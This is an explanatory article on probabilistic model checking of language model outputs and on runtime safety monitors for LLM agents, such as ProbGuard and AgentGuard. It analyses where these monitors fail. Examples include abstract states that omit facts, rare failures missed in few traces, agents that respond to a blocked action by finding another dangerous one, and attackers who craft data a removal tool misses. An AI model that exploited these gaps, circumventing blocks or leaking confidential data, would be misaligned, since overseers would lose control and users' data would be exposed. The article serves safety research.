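*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a program that builds only a small part of the chain. The user supplies a start text, the number L of new tokens, and two limits, α and k. LLMchecker selects next tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches α or it has k of them. Each selected token leads to a new state with a longer text. All other tokens lead to a single final state, which receives the remaining probability. The program repeats this for each new text until it has added L tokens.

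It then labels every text in the tree with a number, such as a sentiment score from −100 to 100 or a measure of how far the text leans towards male or female terms. Storm checks PCTL formulas about these numbers. Given P=? [ F *sentiment* ≥ 30 ], for example, it computes the probability that the text becomes clearly positive at some point.

The method works because a few tokens usually have most of the probability. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had a total probability above 90% on average over 153 prompts. Even so, with three tokens per step, there are 243 possible texts after five steps and about 3.5 billion after 20.

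The table shows some results for five new tokens. One start text, "The player won because", tested whether the continuation would lean towards male terms. The other, the opening of *Lolita*, tested whether the model would continue the novel almost word for word.

| Question | Model | States | Computed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male terms | Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
| Male terms | Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
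| Male terms | Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| Near-copy of the novel | Gemma 2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| Near-copy of the novel | Gemma 7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |

For Mistral, LLMchecker needed more than six hours to generate the tree, and Storm took almost seven more to build and check the model.

### What happens to the discarded texts

The tree's share of the total probability shrinks with every token. If the program keeps a fraction α = 0.95 of the probability at each step, a tree 20 tokens deep contains 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of the total. To keep 99% over 20 tokens, α would have to be 0.9995, and over 1,000 tokens it would have to be 0.99999.

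LLMchecker doesn't renormalise the kept probabilities (scale them up to add up to 1). Gross and colleagues mention this option but prefer to stay close to the model's own probabilities. Suppose the tree contains 36% of the probability, and the texts in it that break a rule have a total probability of 0.0036. LLMchecker returns 0.0036. Renormalising would give 0.01, which is correct only if the discarded texts break the rule as often as the kept ones. Without that assumption, the true probability could be anything from 0.0036 to 0.644.

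The result is therefore a lower bound, as long as the final state doesn't count as the event. For a harmful event, a high value proves that the model has a fault, but a low value proves very little. Gemma 7B continues the novel almost word for word with a probability of at least 0.33, whatever the discarded texts contain. The 0.0003 for Llama is much less informative because that test used α = 0.8, so the tree might contain only 33% of the probability after five tokens. A readability test used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, where the guaranteed share is less than 1%. The published results don't include the discarded probability, which is needed to calculate an upper bound.

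With two new tokens and practically no limit on k, the computed probability of male terms for Gemma 2B was 0.005, from a tree with 9,637 states. Setting k = 9 reduced the tree to 499 states and the computed probability to 0.004.

### A planner with perfect accuracy

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, calculate an upper bound as well. Their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It abandons a text when the text's total probability falls below 0.0001 or when it reaches 20 tokens. Every path in the tree ends in one of four ways:

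- success, if the text is complete
- invalid, if the text breaks the rules of the output format
- low probability, if the program has dropped the token or the text as too unlikely
- truncated, if the text has reached the length limit.

Let φ be a property of complete texts, and let P_D be a probability in the tree. The model's true probability P(φ) then satisfies

P_D(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(truncated).

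The lower bound holds because each kept path has the same probability in the tree as in the model. The upper bound counts every abandoned text as if it would have satisfied φ. It excludes invalid texts because no later token can repair a format error.

The main test used a small GPT-2 network with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The network takes a description of a mechanical part, including its geometry, holes and surface finish, and generates a sequence of manufacturing operations. Other researchers had trained eight versions of it on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible descriptions. Spieker and colleagues built a chain for every test part of every version, which gave 37,554 chains, and ran 262,878 checks on them with PRISM.

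One requirement was that a plan begin with one shaping operation, followed by any operations that remove material and then any finishing operations. The last column below gives the share of parts for which the lower bound on the probability of a correctly ordered plan was at least 0.9.

| Training share | Accuracy | Average probability of success | Parts with a bound of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
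| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The accuracy figures are for greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token. By this measure, the last five versions are equally good. But a factory that sampled tokens from the version trained on 15% would get a different plan more than 9% of the time.

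These other plans aren't necessarily wrong. From the 10% version onwards, no plan in the trees had its operations in the wrong order, and almost all the missing probability belongs to plans that the program abandoned. Spieker and colleagues describe the remainder for the 70% version as valid alternatives, but the trees don't contain those plans, so they can't confirm this. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% for a sample of 200 parts raised the average probability of success only from 0.975 to 0.981. The researchers also warn that the model could still produce a misordered plan even if none appears in a tree.

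The version trained on 1% of the parts had the clearest faults. For one part, its most likely misordered plan started with grinding, a finishing operation, and had a probability of 0.0035. Greedy decoding would never have produced this plan. However, this version was wrong about half the time under greedy decoding, so ordinary testing would also have ruled out the version.

The program can tighten the bounds by reopening the abandoned branches with the most probability. Five rounds of this reduced the median low-probability share from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version, whose probability is spread over far too many texts.

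The results also depend on temperature. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts met the 0.9 bound at temperatures up to 1, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3.

A user can also draw several plans and keep one that passes the ordering check. If each draw passes with probability p, at least one of N draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With the 1% version at temperature 0.5, ten draws almost always included a correctly ordered plan. But a correctly ordered plan can still be wrong for the part, and the ten draws included the correct plan for only 56% of parts, compared with 47% for greedy decoding.

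### Molecules and larger models

The same study tested a network with 87 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, and the trees for 200 short start strings had 13,150 states on average. Each tree took about nine minutes. A chemistry program then checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule.

For 110 of the 200 start strings, the tree contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, the complete strings together had an average probability of 0.248 and the valid ones 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings went to invalid molecules. Since three quarters of the total probability lay outside the complete strings, the true share of invalid molecules could be quite different.

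LLMchecker handled models with 7 billion weights, but only for up to ten tokens. For longer texts, sampling is usually more practical. If 299 independently drawn answers to a prompt all obey a rule, the probability of a violation is below 1% at a confidence level of 95%. This works for a model of any size, as long as someone can check the answers. To establish the same limit with certainty, an analyst would need a tree whose omitted answers have a total probability below 1%.

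A tree is better than random sampling at finding specific unlikely texts. The misordered plan has probability 0.0035, so 100 random draws would include it only about 30% of the time, while the tree always contains it.

### Learning a chain from an agent's behaviour

Language models also control agents that read files, send emails or operate household devices. The exact state of such an agent includes its whole context window and the relevant part of the outside world. Researchers therefore group situations into a few abstract states and estimate the transition probabilities from recorded runs, called traces.

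Very few studies of language-model agents have used probabilistic models for verification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of these agents. Only one, on a monitor called ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model as its formal basis. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier works they had missed, including AgentGuard, which also uses probabilistic model checking. The true number is therefore higher than one, but probably still small.

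*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These give at most eight abstract states, and the program removes impossible combinations.

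ProbGuard then counts the transitions in the traces. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ the number of states that can follow i. The estimated probability is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Laplace smoothing adds 1 to each count, so that moves that are possible but never occurred get a positive probability. If the agent left a state 30 times and three states can follow it, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

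While the agent is working, ProbGuard uses PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from the current state, P=? [ G ¬*unsafe* ]. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition. It can also stop the agent. For rules with deadlines, it adds a countdown to the state.

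Calculating the probability takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but ProbGuard can calculate it in advance for every abstract state. Looking up the result then takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

### Household tasks and traffic laws

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They learned a chain for each task from 30 traces. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that no run counts as both unsafe and completed.

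| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 22% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour largely because it ends most runs. Warnings look more useful than stopping runs. At θ = 0.5, both left the same number of runs unfinished, but warnings resulted in fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks.

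An agent can also respond to a blocked action by finding another dangerous one. In another study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules but contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. With θ = 0.3, it gave no false alarms in the safe test runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The shortest warning is useless in practice because the calculation takes about 0.1 seconds.

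With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

### How many traces are enough

Under ProbGuard's error bound, given enough traces, the probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true chain's, except with probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 traces.

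For driving, the bound with smoothing is impractical because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so small errors in the rare transitions can greatly change the result. Without smoothing, 185 to 1,016 traces are enough for a single requirement.

The experiments used only 30 traces per scenario, so the error bound doesn't cover them. As a rough guide, the standard sampling formula requires 185 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.1 at this confidence level, and 30 runs give an estimate only to within about 0.25. The monitor might therefore fail to distinguish a safety probability of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the small number and present the experiments as a test of usefulness, not as certification.

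More traces do not help if the abstract states leave out something important. Suppose an office agent is about to send an email. In one run out of five, it has read a confidential file, and it then leaks the contents with probability 0.5. In the other runs it has nothing to leak. If the abstract state records only that the agent is about to send an email, the learned probability of staying safe is 0.9 in every run. A monitor with θ = 0.8 therefore never intervenes, even when the agent has read the file and the real probability is 0.5.

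As with the detector in fog, the expert can correct this by adding the missing fact to the state. But a language model responds to its whole context window, so the state may need many such facts, and the expert has to think of them in advance. Wang and colleagues name this as a main threat to their results, and their error bound doesn't cover it.

Rare failures are another difficulty. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the probability that 30 traces contain no failure is 0.74. Without smoothing, the monitor may then compute a safety probability of 1. Smoothing adds a path to failure, but its probability depends on the number of traces and possible moves rather than the actual danger. If the true probability of a move is one in 10,000, the 3% from the earlier example is 300 times too high, which can cause false alarms.

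### When the agent changes

A new model or prompt changes the chain. In LLMchecker's tests, replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms considerably more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". ProbGuard's warnings also change the prompt. After the first warning, the chain still describes an agent that has received no warnings, so its later predictions may be wrong. Stopping the agent instead of warning it avoids this problem.

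*AgentGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that observes an agent's inputs and outputs while the agent works, translates them into events, and uses these to build and update a Markov decision process (MDP). A model checker then computes probabilities from the current MDP. An MDP can separate the agent's choice of action from the outcome of that action, so if only the agent's choices change, the estimated outcome probabilities may still be valid.

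Such a model can still lag behind changes in the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent failed in 10 of its first 1,000 runs, and a new language model then raises its failure rate to 10%. After 100 more runs with 10 failures, the pooled estimate is 20/1,100, or 1.8%. The monitor could discard the old runs, but it would then have only 100 to learn from. Because the monitor learns during operation, some failures also happen before it can predict them.

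*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) places AgentGuard among monitors that provide local safeguards, and argues that most work of this kind still lacks a connection to the system's requirements, simulations and audit records.

### Bounding the risk of a tool call

A monitor that checks each action as the agent proposes it does not need to predict the agent's behaviour. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether an agent may send data to an outsider. The uncertainty comes from the tools, such as a classifier that detects confidential text or a program that removes it.

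Suppose a classifier gives one message a probability of 0.45 of containing confidential information, and another a probability of 0.25. A monitor that checks each message separately and blocks those above 0.5 would let both pass. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

In a longer example, the agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to a supplier. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

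0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272.

The monitor doesn't assume independence. In the worst case, the removal fails only when file A is confidential, and never when file B is. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The difference is small here but can grow with the number of steps. If the agent runs the same removal tool twice on a file, assuming independence would reduce the calculated failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, although the tool will probably miss the same text both times.

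The exact worst case requires a variable for every combination of facts, which soon takes too long to calculate while an agent is working. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the exact worst case, but it may be above it, so the monitor can block a harmless action. On benchmarks for agents that use a command line or other tools, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

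This method needs correct failure rates for the tools, which engineers can bound with Clopper-Pearson intervals, but it doesn't need the language model's token probabilities or a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour. It also assumes that attackers can't influence the failure rates, which is a strong assumption for an agent that reads documents from strangers. If an attacker could write confidential data into file A in a form that the removal tool always misses, the tool's failure probability would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the worst-case probability of a leak would rise from 0.3 to 1.
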